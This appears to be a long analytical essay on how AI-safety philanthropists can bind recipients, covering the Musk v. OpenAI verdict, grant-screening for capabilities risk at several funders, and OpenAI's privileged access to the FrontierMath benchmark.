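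On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise. She accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Each period normally starts when the plaintiff discovers the problem or should have discovered it. Musk sued in August 2024, after withdrawing a state court suit he had filed that February. He therefore needed to show that he could not reasonably have discovered the breach before August 2021, or August 2022 for the enrichment claim.

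That was difficult because Musk had testified before trial that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017. He had seen the term sheet in 2018 and the announcement in 2019, the year Microsoft publicly invested $1 billion. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk said he realised gradually, in three phases, the last beginning around 2022, and his lawyers said the breach became clear only with Microsoft's $10 billion deal in early 2023. Their account was plausible enough to get past the judge in January, but to accept it the jury had to believe that Musk did not yet know OpenAI had changed when he called it captured.

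### What nobody decided

The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly, or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he tried to hire away its staff for a rival.

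William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the verdict "substantive" because, he said, it meant Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said the verdict rested on a technical defence and thought the evidence of a breach was strong. Savitt has a point, because the jury rejected Musk's account of what he knew and when. But the verdict form had no question about Musk's motives, and a jury can decide that a claim is too old without deciding whether it had merit.

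Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit and, in a statement reported by The Decoder (2026), called the result "a calendar technicality". The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, because the date on which someone should have known something is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely reopen those. An appeal would probably not address the trust question. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the court will consider only a narrow legal point about timing, and concludes that private individuals are an unreliable way to hold nonprofits to their purposes.

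Few private individuals were better placed than Musk to try to enforce a donor's purpose in court. He had co-founded and co-chaired OpenAI, and he could afford any lawyer in the country. Most donors would have given up before the judge ruled on whether they could sue.

### Rewriting a general support letter

Suppose a foundation wants to give $3 million to a nonprofit AI laboratory. A typical general support letter might contain only this:

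> The Foundation will pay the Laboratory $3 million over three years to support its mission of developing artificial intelligence safely for the benefit of humanity.

Everyone can sign that, and almost nothing the Laboratory does will break it. A version with enforceable terms might read:

> 1. The Laboratory will hold the grant in trust and use it only to test AI models for dangerous behaviour and to publish the results. It will not use the grant to make models perform better.
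> 2. Each January the Laboratory will report what it has spent, and list any grant-funded staff, code or data it has moved to another organisation. It will give the Foundation 60 days' written notice of any event in clause 3.
> 3. A trigger event occurs if the Laboratory moves more than a tenth of its research staff or intellectual property to a company that can pay profits to investors, or begins training a general-purpose model for sale.
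> 4. After a trigger event, the Foundation may stop payments and require the Laboratory to return all unspent grant money or pay it to [a second charity].
> 5. The Foundation and the second charity may each enforce this letter in court. The Foundation will set aside $150,000 for that purpose.

A lawyer would have to adapt this to the state and to both sides' tax positions. A donor who has taken a tax deduction usually can't get the money back, which is one reason to name a second charity, as the donor did in the L.B. case.

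If Musk's gifts had carried a defined purpose like the one in clause 1, OpenAI could hardly have argued that they were for its general purposes. The judge would have had to interpret one sentence instead of ten years of emails. But the clause controls only the grant money, so OpenAI could still have trained its models with other donations. Spending on rent is even harder to restrict, because safety researchers share a building with everyone else.

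The reporting duty would have informed Musk of the transfers of intellectual property and staff, which the judge found no sign he had been told about. It might also have hurt him, because the time limit for suing starts to run once a donor has a written report, and Musk had not responded to the term sheet Altman sent him in 2018. A funder who asks for reports therefore needs someone assigned to read them.

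With a trigger event, a donor can point to a fact with a date instead of arguing about when a charity has drifted too far. Under clause 3, OpenAI's move of its staff and technology into the for-profit arm would have been a breach, whatever the founders had intended. Musk could still have sued too late, because California allows four years to sue on a written contract. If the transfer took place in 2019, his time would have run out in 2023, months before he first went to court. He would also have needed a later trigger, such as the removal of the profit cap, which his lawyers dated to the 2023 Microsoft deal.

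The right to recover unspent money would have achieved the least. Musk's quarterly payments ended in 2017, and OpenAI argued at trial that it had spent his donations long before he sued. By 2019 he could have stopped paying the rent, but he was free to do that without such a right. The value was in what OpenAI had built. An expert witness for Musk traced $134 billion of that value to his gifts, and a clause about unspent funds would not cover it. A funder who cares about the results has to negotiate rights over them at the start, such as a requirement to publish certain research or keep it from commercial use.

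Naming an enforcer would have spared Musk a long dispute over his right to sue, and could have provided a better plaintiff. By 2024 Musk owned xAI, a direct competitor, and OpenAI told the jury that he was suing to hold back a rival. The judge remarked on the irony that he objected to OpenAI's for-profit structure while building a for-profit AI company. A second charity that stood to receive the money would have had a simpler motive, although it might have hesitated to sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars over a few million.

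### Could Musk have got these terms?

Musk had a much better chance of getting written terms than Open Philanthropy did. In September 2017 he was a board member and one of OpenAI's largest donors, and he was already withholding money until he got a firm commitment. He got an enthusiastic email instead. If he had asked the founders to sign something like clause 3, Brockman's notes suggest that at least one of them would have balked. Musk would then have learned in 2017 what he says he learned in 2023, and would have kept most of the money he later spent on rent. I think this is the best argument for written terms.

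 A recipient that refuses to sign has told the funder something useful before any more money moves.

The terms would also have had drawbacks. A clause against moving staff into a company would have made it harder to raise the capital the founders wanted and to offer researchers shares, and some researchers would have gone to Google. It would also have blocked Musk's own plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla. A donor who writes a strict trigger has to be confident that the organisation will never have a good reason to set it off, or be willing to waive the clause when it does.

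### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar complaint publicly instead of in court. In 2021 he donated Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, to the Future of Life Institute. The gift was worth several hundred million dollars on paper. In March 2026 Buterin said that the institute's strategy had moved away from the one he was shown at the time of the gift.

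If that strategy was only a plan the institute showed him, Buterin would face much the same difficulty as Musk. A donor who likes a charity's plan has not necessarily made it a condition of the gift. Buterin would need evidence that he gave the money for that plan and that the institute accepted it on those terms. He may also have waited too long. The institute's best-known campaign, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, appeared in March 2023. A court could decide that a donor who objected to such campaigning should have noticed it then, and three years from that date had passed, or nearly passed, when Buterin spoke.

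The clause on unspent money would have helped Buterin far more than Musk. OpenAI spent Musk's donations roughly as they arrived, but a small nonprofit that receives hundreds of millions of dollars at once will hold much of it for years. A term sending the unspent balance to another charity after a defined change of strategy could have redirected a large sum. The institute might reasonably have objected that a campaigning organisation has to change its strategy as circumstances change, and AI changed a great deal between 2021 and 2026.

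Buterin also gave up the power to withhold later payments, which Musk used in 2017. Paying in instalments of a joke currency would have been risky, because its price could collapse in a week. He could instead have asked the institute to sell the coins immediately and put the proceeds in a separate fund that would release a share each year as long as the agreed programme continued.

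## Screening applications for capabilities risk: the Long-Term Future Fund and other AI safety funders

Musk and Buterin both objected years after donating. A funder that screens applicants can object before it pays and doesn't need a court, but it has to predict what people will do with the money and with the skills they gain from the funded work.

The Long-Term Future Fund and its offshoot, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which launched in December 2023 to concentrate on AI, have discussed this problem publicly at some length. According to the ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, its advisers include staff from frontier AI companies. These advisers can tell which techniques a company would find useful, but they may be slow to see their own employer's progress as harmful.

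### How the ARM Fund scores an application

According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one assessor studies the application, writes up its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. The other fund managers can then read the write-up and add their own scores. The application passes if the average is above a threshold, "likely" between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers then check matters such as charity law, but almost every application passes this review, so the managers have to catch any capabilities risk while scoring.

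The Long-Term Future Fund and other AI safety funders try to exclude work that may make AI progress significantly faster, as well as "safety-washing", which makes dangerous AI look safe and so encourages complacency. The ARM Fund otherwise chooses projects much like a venture capital firm, and will back one that will probably fail, provided that success would be valuable enough. But an investor can usually lose no more than the investment, whereas a grant can leave the world worse off than if the funder had kept the money.

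Averaging the scores gives a worried assessor a lot of influence, but not a veto. Suppose four managers score a project at +4 and a fifth, who thinks it would speed up AI a lot, scores it at −5. The average is 2.2 and the project fails. If the fifth manager is only fairly worried and gives −2, the average is 2.8, and whether the project passes depends on that month's threshold.

The funding threshold depends on the budget. The Long-Term Future Fund's was between 2.0 and 2.5 for much of its history, and later rose to 2.9 when money was short. Because a single score covers both a project's merit and its possible danger, a fund that lowers its threshold when it has more money also relaxes its check on capabilities risk, perhaps without anyone deciding to. A separate risk score with a fixed limit would avoid this.

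The ARM Fund still publishes this process, but it now distributes some of its money another way. It planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka launched in 2026. There, as Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons*, each evaluator ranks projects by priority, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow. The ARM Fund can use its own scores to rank projects. But no evaluator or funder can block a grant another wants to make, so a project that most of them consider dangerous can still get money from a single funder who likes it. Evaluators also earn 2 per cent of the money that follows their recommendations but nothing for talking a funder out of a grant, although an evaluator who gives good warnings may win more trust, and so more money to direct.

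EA Funds describes the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the *Transformative AI Fund*, as "tolerant of failure", with grants typically of $10,000 to $150,000 for new projects. At the launch, EA Funds said that most grants would achieve little and that an occasional big success would make up for the rest, but it did not mention any check for capabilities risk. The new managers may well check for it anyway, but applicants and donors can't tell.

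### What fund managers told a worried donor

In 2023, a potential donor told the Long-Term Future Fund's managers online that they would have given $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they hadn't worried that AI safety was a front for funding capabilities. The donor invited the managers to reassure other people, and noted that some of the people involved had ties to Anthropic.

A manager who mostly assessed forecasting and biosecurity grants declined to give that reassurance. The manager doubted that anyone trying to improve the long-term future could be much more than 60 or 70 per cent confident that a given action would do more good than harm. A grant works only if a long chain of assumptions holds, and it can backfire in many ways. For example, promising research can turn out to be a dead end that wastes other people's time, or a modest safety improvement can lead a company to push capabilities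 further than it otherwise would.

A funder can still hope to do well over many grants. If each of 100 equal-sized grants had a 60 per cent chance of doing good and a 40 per cent chance of doing the same amount of harm, and the results were independent, the good grants would outnumber the bad about 97 per cent of the time. But the manager thought that real grants tend to rest on the same view of the world, so they can all fail together, and that one very bad grant can cancel the benefit of all the others. If all 100 succeeded or failed together, the chance of doing more good than harm would be only 60 per cent.

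The same manager thought the fund was probably better at avoiding capabilities spillover than most similar funders, but gave the donor several reasons for concern. The managers were on average more hopeful than many of their readers about aligning systems like today's, an approach that probably has more spillover than abstract theory. Some grantees went on to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The fund also had not tracked its harmful grants well enough to name its ten worst. This is the most damaging admission, because the fund can't tell whether its screening works without knowing which grants did harm.

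Another manager, who worked at ARC Evals (a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), thought the donor was worried about the wrong people. The manager argued that the overwhelming majority of people from the AI safety community who had advanced capabilities had meant to. GPT-3, for example, was not a side effect of alignment research. The main exception was some of the early applied work on RLHF. The manager guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that only touches on it, so safety work should add little to capabilities compared with what capabilities researchers achieve.

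The ARC Evals researcher also thought the fund's shortage of money was probably sending more people to Anthropic. Some were interviewing for its capabilities teams because they wanted a reasonably secure job near AI safety and nothing else was available. The more cautious manager agreed this was true while money was so short. With more to spend, though, the fund would again pay promising newcomers to build their skills, and those grants were more likely to end in capabilities work.

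Both managers had an interest in defending the fund, and neither had counted cases. But the claim about intentions fits the best-known examples. It implies that screening research plans for results that might advance capabilities addresses only the smaller part of the problem. The larger part is people who later decide to build AI themselves, and a research plan gives little sign of that.

### How accurate does a screen have to be?

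Suppose 1,000 people apply, all of them good enough to fund, and 20 of them would later speed AI up. The funder's assessors catch 16 of the 20, which would be impressive, but they also wrongly reject one in ten of the other 980, or 98 people. About six in seven of the 114 applicants they reject would not have sped AI up.

Call the average harm from a bad grant *H* and the average benefit of a good one *G*. Screening prevents 16*H* of harm and gives up 98*G* of benefit, so it pays only if *H* is more than about six times *G*. In general, if *b* is the share of applicants who would speed AI up, *c* the share of those whom the funder catches, and *r* the share of the rest whom it wrongly rejects, screening pays when

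*H*/*G* > (1 − *b*)*r* / *bc*.

The table changes one or two of the invented numbers at a time.

| Would speed AI up, of 1,000 | Caught | Wrongly rejected | *H*/*G* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 4 | about 100 | 25 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 98 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 98 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 3.1 |

The result depends heavily on how common the problem is. A funder that gets applications from start-up founders with experience at AI companies might see about 100 problem applications in every 1,000, and should screen strictly. A funder that mostly supports students studying alignment theory might see 5 in every 1,000, and would do better not to screen them.

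Halving the number of wrong rejections helps more than catching every bad applicant. It lowers the required ratio from 6.1 to 3.1, while perfect detection lowers it only to 4.9. So a funder with a few spare days should probably spend them reviewing the 114 applications it has rejected for capabilities risk. If that second review accepted 49 good applicants and two bad ones, the ratio would fall to 3.5.

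A bad grant for an ordinary safety project with some spillover seems unlikely to do six times as much harm as a good grant does good, especially if the ARC Evals researcher is right that untargeted research contributes only a tenth as much. For a grant that helps someone start a successful AI company, six is probably far too low. People who agree with Habryka about RLHF will use a much larger ratio than people who agree with Christiano. But the relevant ratio is the average over everyone the funder catches, and most of them will never do anything on the scale of ChatGPT.

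Wrongly rejecting a project usually loses less than the project's full value, because the money goes to another project. The simple version also leaves this out. AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. With that much competition, the next project in line may be nearly as good. If it is 80 per cent as good, each wrong rejection loses only a fifth of *G*, and the required ratio drops from 6.1 to 1.2. Wrong rejections therefore do little harm when a funder has far more good applicants than money. They do more harm as money gets easier to find, because there may be no other good project waiting for funding.

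Rejected applicants may take capabilities jobs instead. Suppose 10 of the 98 do so at AI companies, and each does as much harm there as a bad grant would have done. Screening then prevents a net 6 cases of harm instead of 16, and the required ratio rises to 16. If 16 of the 98 take such jobs, screening isn't worthwhile at any ratio. One more engineer at a large company probably does less harm than a bad grant, since the company would have hired someone else. But a funder that turns down a capable researcher over a vague worry should at least consider where that person will work instead.

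### Screening projects and screening views

Besides judging what a project might lead to, the funder could judge what applicants believe and prefer those who share its fears about AI. This could help even after the grant ends, because a researcher who thinks faster AI is dangerous still has a reason to turn down a lucrative job or keep a useful technique private when nobody is checking. Epoch AI's critics later argued over whether it should have hired forecasters partly based on their views.

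Coefficient Giving has stated a different policy. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, lukeprog (2024), whose team handled AI governance grants, sought to correct misconceptions about how the organisation chose its AI and biosecurity grants. The post described it as fine and normal for grantees to disagree with the funder, even substantially. The organisation had funded hundreds of people who rejected major premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all, and grantees often argued for opposite policies. According to lukeprog, a refusal did not imply disapproval, and most guesses about the reasons for one were wrong.

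There are good practical reasons not to require applicants to believe that AI is dangerous. A researcher who doubts the danger may spot a weak experiment that believers would accept, and a government official is more likely to trust a warning from someone who did not start out convinced. A test of beliefs is also easy to pass, because applicants can repeat the funder's public views.

Past cases also suggest that screening applicants by their views works poorly. One of the managers in the 2023 exchange pointed out that DeepMind's founders started the company partly because they were concerned about safety, and met their first funder through Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI. Open Philanthropy thought in 2017 that OpenAI's leaders shared its values. DeepMind's founders and OpenAI's leaders would all have passed a test of whether they took the dangers of AI seriously,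 and they concluded that they should build it themselves.

A funder that considers applicants' views would learn more by asking what they think people should do about the dangers they fear. It could ask whether they think careful people should be at the frontier so that careless people aren't there alone, and whether they would join or start a company for that reason. Many thoughtful people answer yes, and a funder may agree with them, but the answer is a better guide to their next job than any statement of concern. The ARM Fund puts more weight on conduct than on views. It looks at track records, tries to avoid people who might commit academic fraud, and welcomes a range of opinions about the dangers among its own grantmakers.

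### When one funder's refusal is final

An applicant with a good project can try elsewhere if a small fund mistakenly turns it down, but a mistaken rejection by Coefficient Giving is harder to get around. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, and that it gave the AI safety group Redwood Research $36 million last November. That grant exceeds everything the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in nine years. An organisation that needs several million dollars a year has few other places to go, so work that Coefficient Giving declines to fund may not happen.

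Screening affects even people who never apply, because researchers choose topics partly by what they think the largest funder will support. A founder may drop an idea because of a rumour about what that funder wants. Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other philanthropists, so it could influence money it did not control, although it said these donors declined most of its recommendations.

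Donors' preferences can limit what a funder's staff are able to support, as a case unrelated to capabilities shows. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, decided to leave several small areas and not to enter some new ones. One of the new areas was research into whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Good Ventures was willing to fund such work again by October 2025, but for more than a year one couple's preference had cut the field off from its main source of money. Open Philanthropy itself called this degree of dependence on one funder a structural risk. Critics said it also weakened the policy on disagreement, because the staff might welcome a dissenting applicant whom the donors would not.

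Having many funders makes good projects more likely to get money, but also bad ones. Suppose again that each funder wrongly accepts 20 per cent of bad applicants and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones. If two funders judge independently, a good applicant has only a 1 per cent chance of being rejected by both, but a bad applicant has a 36 per cent chance of getting money from at least one. With five funders, a good applicant is almost certain to find support, but a bad one also has about a two-in-three chance. A single dominant funder can keep a dangerous project from getting charitable money, but it will just as effectively keep out the good projects it misjudges.

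Real funders are not independent, because they read the same forums and hire from the same small group. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the old Long-Term Future Fund team planned to distribute most of its remaining $3.7 million or so through Lightcone Commons, with some of the same people evaluating applications. With applicants' consent, it also sent almost all of its applications there. An application that one group of managers would once have decided on now goes to many funders and evaluators who disagree sharply about AI. This helps applicants with unusual ideas, but it gives any one funder's concern about capabilities much less influence.

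New money will probably push further in this direction. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects existing funders' advice to guide some of the new money, but well under half. Roughly half of the new money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which Berger does not expect to defer to Coefficient Giving at all. Much of the rest will come from people who got rich at Anthropic. Many of these donors care about safety, but few are likely to see working at a frontier AI company as a harm to screen for.

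### Scoring rubrics and governance documents

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a long complaint about how AI safety funders make decisions. Five of them had turned the group down, and it had run out of money to pay its staff. The head objected that none of them used a written rubric, a list of criteria with a set number of points for each. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria for AI governance grants, including whether applicants understood the risks of their own work, but its rejection letter included no scores. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5, but the critic thought this only turned an overall impression into a number.

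The critic had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where panels awarded points for measures such as the share of clients with health insurance and published the totals. The critic accepted that funders might overrule the scores, but wanted them to explain why when they did.

In response, a Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, but the critic gave several counterexamples. The manager's better argument was that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles. Another grantmaker feared that groups would try to score well on formal criteria by, for instance, booking hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. After publication, one manager added that very few qualified people want to make grants full time, so funders depend on part-timers with little spare time.

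Chasing points would be a particular problem with capabilities risk. An applicant who knows that a funder marks down training environments will call the project an evaluation. But assessors could use a rubric without publishing it, and a short one might be enough:

- Could an AI developer train a model on the results, or use them to compare training methods?
- Would a frontier AI company pay for this work if the funder did not?
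- How many other people are close to the same result?
- What do the applicants expect to do when the grant ends?

Two assessors would often answer these questions differently, and comparing their answers would show them what to discuss, which an average score of 2.8 does not. The funder could also check the written answers five years later.

Funders already ask applicants what they will research, how they will spend the money and what they have achieved. In *Should AI Safety Funders Require Governance Documentation?*, WillPearson (2025) proposes that they also ask how a group decides what to work on, handles safety concerns, settles disagreements and notices that it is drifting from its priorities. Clinical trials, nuclear plants and space missions keep records of this kind, though WillPearson acknowledges not having worked in those fields. Language models would make the documents quick to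 write, and over time funders could build up a shared library of objections and solutions.

The question about drift is a good one because Musk and Buterin both complained of drift. If a laboratory had written down in advance who decides whether to publish techniques that make models more capable, and on what grounds, it would find it harder to publish one without thinking. But if a language model can produce a governance document in minutes, a funder learns almost nothing from it about how the group behaves, so the ease that WillPearson counts as an advantage is also the weak point. Clinical trial records are useful partly because inspectors compare them with what happened. A funder could do a modest version of this by asking, at renewal, for two or three real decisions and the objections people raised at the time. Answering would take a small team an afternoon, and the answers would be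 much harder to invent than a governance document.

No AI safety funder seems to have published figures that would show whether its screening works. An outside evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund may provide some. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that EA Funds has agreed to one in early 2027. The evaluators will be able to look at what the grantees did, but they would also have to trace rejected applicants to find out how many good people the screen turns away.

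## Limits on how the work is used: the FrontierMath benchmark

A funder that has accepted a project can still try to control who uses the results. That is hard with benchmarks, which are as useful to developers as to the public.

A developer can exploit a benchmark in two ways. It can train a model on the problems and solutions, which mainly misleads the public, because a high score may then only show that the model remembers the answers. It can also test many experimental versions of a model on the problems, without training on them, and keep the version that does best. This second use is a capabilities spillover, and a rule against training on the problems doesn't prevent it.

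Both worries came up over FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

### What OpenAI paid for and what it could see

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained in January 2025. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could see all the problems and most of the solutions. Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 whose solutions it would keep to itself, so that it could run independent tests.

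Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, up from a previous best of 2 per cent. That day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see them.

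More than 60 mathematicians had contributed under confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in shared online editors. In January one of Epoch's contractors complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians had no idea OpenAI was involved. The contractor thought they should have known, before agreeing to do the work, that it might be used for capabilities.

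Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments and said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. A few days later, Epoch acknowledged in a formal statement that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. These accounts can both be true if the contract barred Epoch only from naming OpenAI, but then Epoch could have told the mathematicians that the sponsor was an AI company, which was what mattered most to many of them.

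### An unwritten promise about training

Besiroglu also said that Epoch had a "verbal agreement" with OpenAI that the materials would not be used in model training. Fortune (2025) reported this along with the apology. One reader told Epoch to get the agreement in writing, and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had contributed problems replied that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring either, because outsiders could not check it and developers often train on data without noticing. Someone else pointed out that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

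An oral promise can be legally binding, but Epoch was in a weak position to enforce this one. OpenAI owned the problems and had already commissioned a harder set. The mathematicians were bound to secrecy, and no one has said that they had any agreement with OpenAI.

The promise also covered only training. Several commenters were more concerned about testing, because a company that holds the problems can run them as often as it likes on small or half-trained models. If Epoch kept the problems and graded only finished models, the company would get one score every few months, which is much less useful for research. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, answered that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". The contractor had passed on a rumour that it had, and accepted that the rumour was wrong if McAleese was right.

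McAleese's account is plausible. The mathematicians had started writing problems only around September 2024, which left little time to use them. FrontierMath was also not yet much use for comparing training methods. A model that scores 2 per cent solves six of 300 problems, and if a new training method raises that to seven, the gain could easily be luck. But the benchmark became more useful as scores rose, and McAleese was speaking only about o1 and o3.

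One commenter on the dispute explained the risks in detail but still guessed that the benchmark did more good than harm, since the public would learn more about what was coming. A critic doubted that this knowledge was worth the lost time, partly because Epoch's leaders were not telling people much about the dangers along with the scores.

A philanthropic funder might have avoided the problem by buying the benchmark. One reader estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $4.1 million in general support from Open Philanthropy in April 2024 alone. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before settling on OpenAI, so it seems to have been open to other offers.

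### What the held-back problems can detect

In April 2025, o3 scored about 10 per cent on Epoch's own test, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, and the set of problems had changed since, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But for the four months before Epoch's test, the public had only OpenAI's figure.

A private test set lets an outsider look for a breach without access to the company's records. If a model does much better on problems the company has seen than on equally hard ones it hasn't, the company has probably used them somehow. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made this comparison in 2026. In the main set (Tiers 1–3), OpenAI had all 290 problems and the solutions to 237. In the harder Tier 4 set, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20 entirely.

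GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the rest. On Tier 4, however, it solved 55 per cent of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25 per cent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a similar Tier 4 pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 50 per cent of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 18 per cent of the others.

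These results give no sign of cheating, but they could not have revealed a small amount of it. Only 53 solutions in the main set were held back, so the gap has to reach about 15 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. A developer could gain 10 points from the solutions it had and probably escape notice. On Tier 4, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so the held-back problems may be easier, which would hide any advantage on the others. To make the comparison fair, a benchmark's owner should hold back more problems and choose them at random.

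Testing a model can also leak the problems, because the tester has to send them to the computers that run it. For data security, Epoch ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on servers run by another firm, Fireworks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. This is possible only when the developer has released the model for others to run, which OpenAI doesn't do with its best models.

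If the comparison revealed a breach, Epoch could publish the gap and stop treating the company's scores as valid. That would embarrass the company and correct the public record, but it would not undo whatever the company had learned.

### What Epoch changed

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its FrontierMath scores. He committed Epoch to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and offering AI companies access on equal terms, for example by publishing the problems or charging any company the same kind of fee. Epoch would also tell all contributors who was paying and name the funders when it released a benchmark.

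Sevilla wrote that many of Epoch's projects may advance the state of the art, and that Epoch is neutral on whether AI progress is good for society. Epoch will take on work that speeds AI up or slows it down, provided the main purpose is public understanding. Sevilla did not promise to keep benchmarks from helping developers, so a funder who wants tighter limits has to ask for them.

Philanthropic money for the benchmark came later and was small. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, and that December Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of a successor. Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant in October 2026 was for general support.

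In June 2026 Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12 more. Secrecy probably made this worse, since outside mathematicians can't report mistakes in problems they can't see. Of the 338 problems left, 12 are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest. By September the hardest problems, Tier 4, were no longer much of a test, because OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent on them. A limit on how a benchmark is used may therefore need to last only a couple of years, but the benchmark is most useful to a developer during those years.

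The successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of questions that no mathematician has answered, each with a "verifier", a program that checks a proposed solution. Epoch owns the benchmark outright and will sell access to the verifiers to anyone, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. When it launched in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. Epoch's published description of the sale mentions no ban on using the verifiers in training, though developers need programs that automatically mark answers right or wrong for reinforcement learning. The new terms fix the secrecy and the favouritism, but the risk that the benchmark helps developers build more capable AI is about the same as before.

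Epoch went further in September with a fully public benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It contains 68 open problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a computer checks the proofs. Nobody knew a solution to any of them in August 2026, so a model trained before then cannot have memorised one. For later models, Epoch can drop any problem that someone solved before the model's training data ends. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October. This design keeps the scores reliable without relying on secrecy or trust. But any developer can download the whole benchmark and practise on it, so it would suit a funder who wants accurate public information and doesn't mind helping developers a little.

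### Publication, licences and staged access

Publication rules usually push grantees towards openness. The *Systemic AI Safety Grants* from the British government's AI Safety Institute offered up to £200,000 for research on protecting society from AI's effects. Recipients own whatever they produce, but must make every reasonable effort to share the knowledge with the public and release any software under an open-source licence, unless the funding body agrees otherwise in writing. This makes sense for a study of how hospitals or banks might cope with AI, but the same rule would oblige a grantee who developed a new training method to make it available to every AI company.

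A worried funder could use the exception for written agreements to set a different rule, such as a review before publication. The funder would quickly notice if a researcher published without permission, because publication is visible to everyone, but by then it could only stop later payments or refuse another grant. A requirement to publish is easier to enforce after a breach, because the programme's officers stay in regular contact with grantees and a missing paper can still be published a year later.

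A funder or grantee that owns a benchmark can set terms for each user. A written licence could forbid a company to train on the problems or to test unfinished models on them, and could end its access after a breach. But if the company holds a copy, the owner has little chance of noticing a breach without a whistleblower or a suspicious gap in scores. Even if a court awarded the owner money, the company would keep the better model. It is safer for the owner to keep the problems and run every test itself, because it can then count the tests and refuse a company that asks for fifty in a month. The owner would need staff and computing power, and companies might object to sending it unreleased models, though Epoch did get early access to GPT-5.4.

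With staged access, the recipient gets money, data or computing power in steps, and has to meet some standard before each one. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) designed part of its Safeguarded AI programme this way. ARIA (2025) offered small grants to as many as five teams, each grant enough for one or two people to work for three and a half months. Each team would write a technical plan and a plan for the organisation that would carry it out. ARIA planned to then give £18 million to one non-profit organisation. Because the technology might cause harm if the organisation managed risks or security badly, ARIA required it to "push the frontier on organisational governance and security standards".

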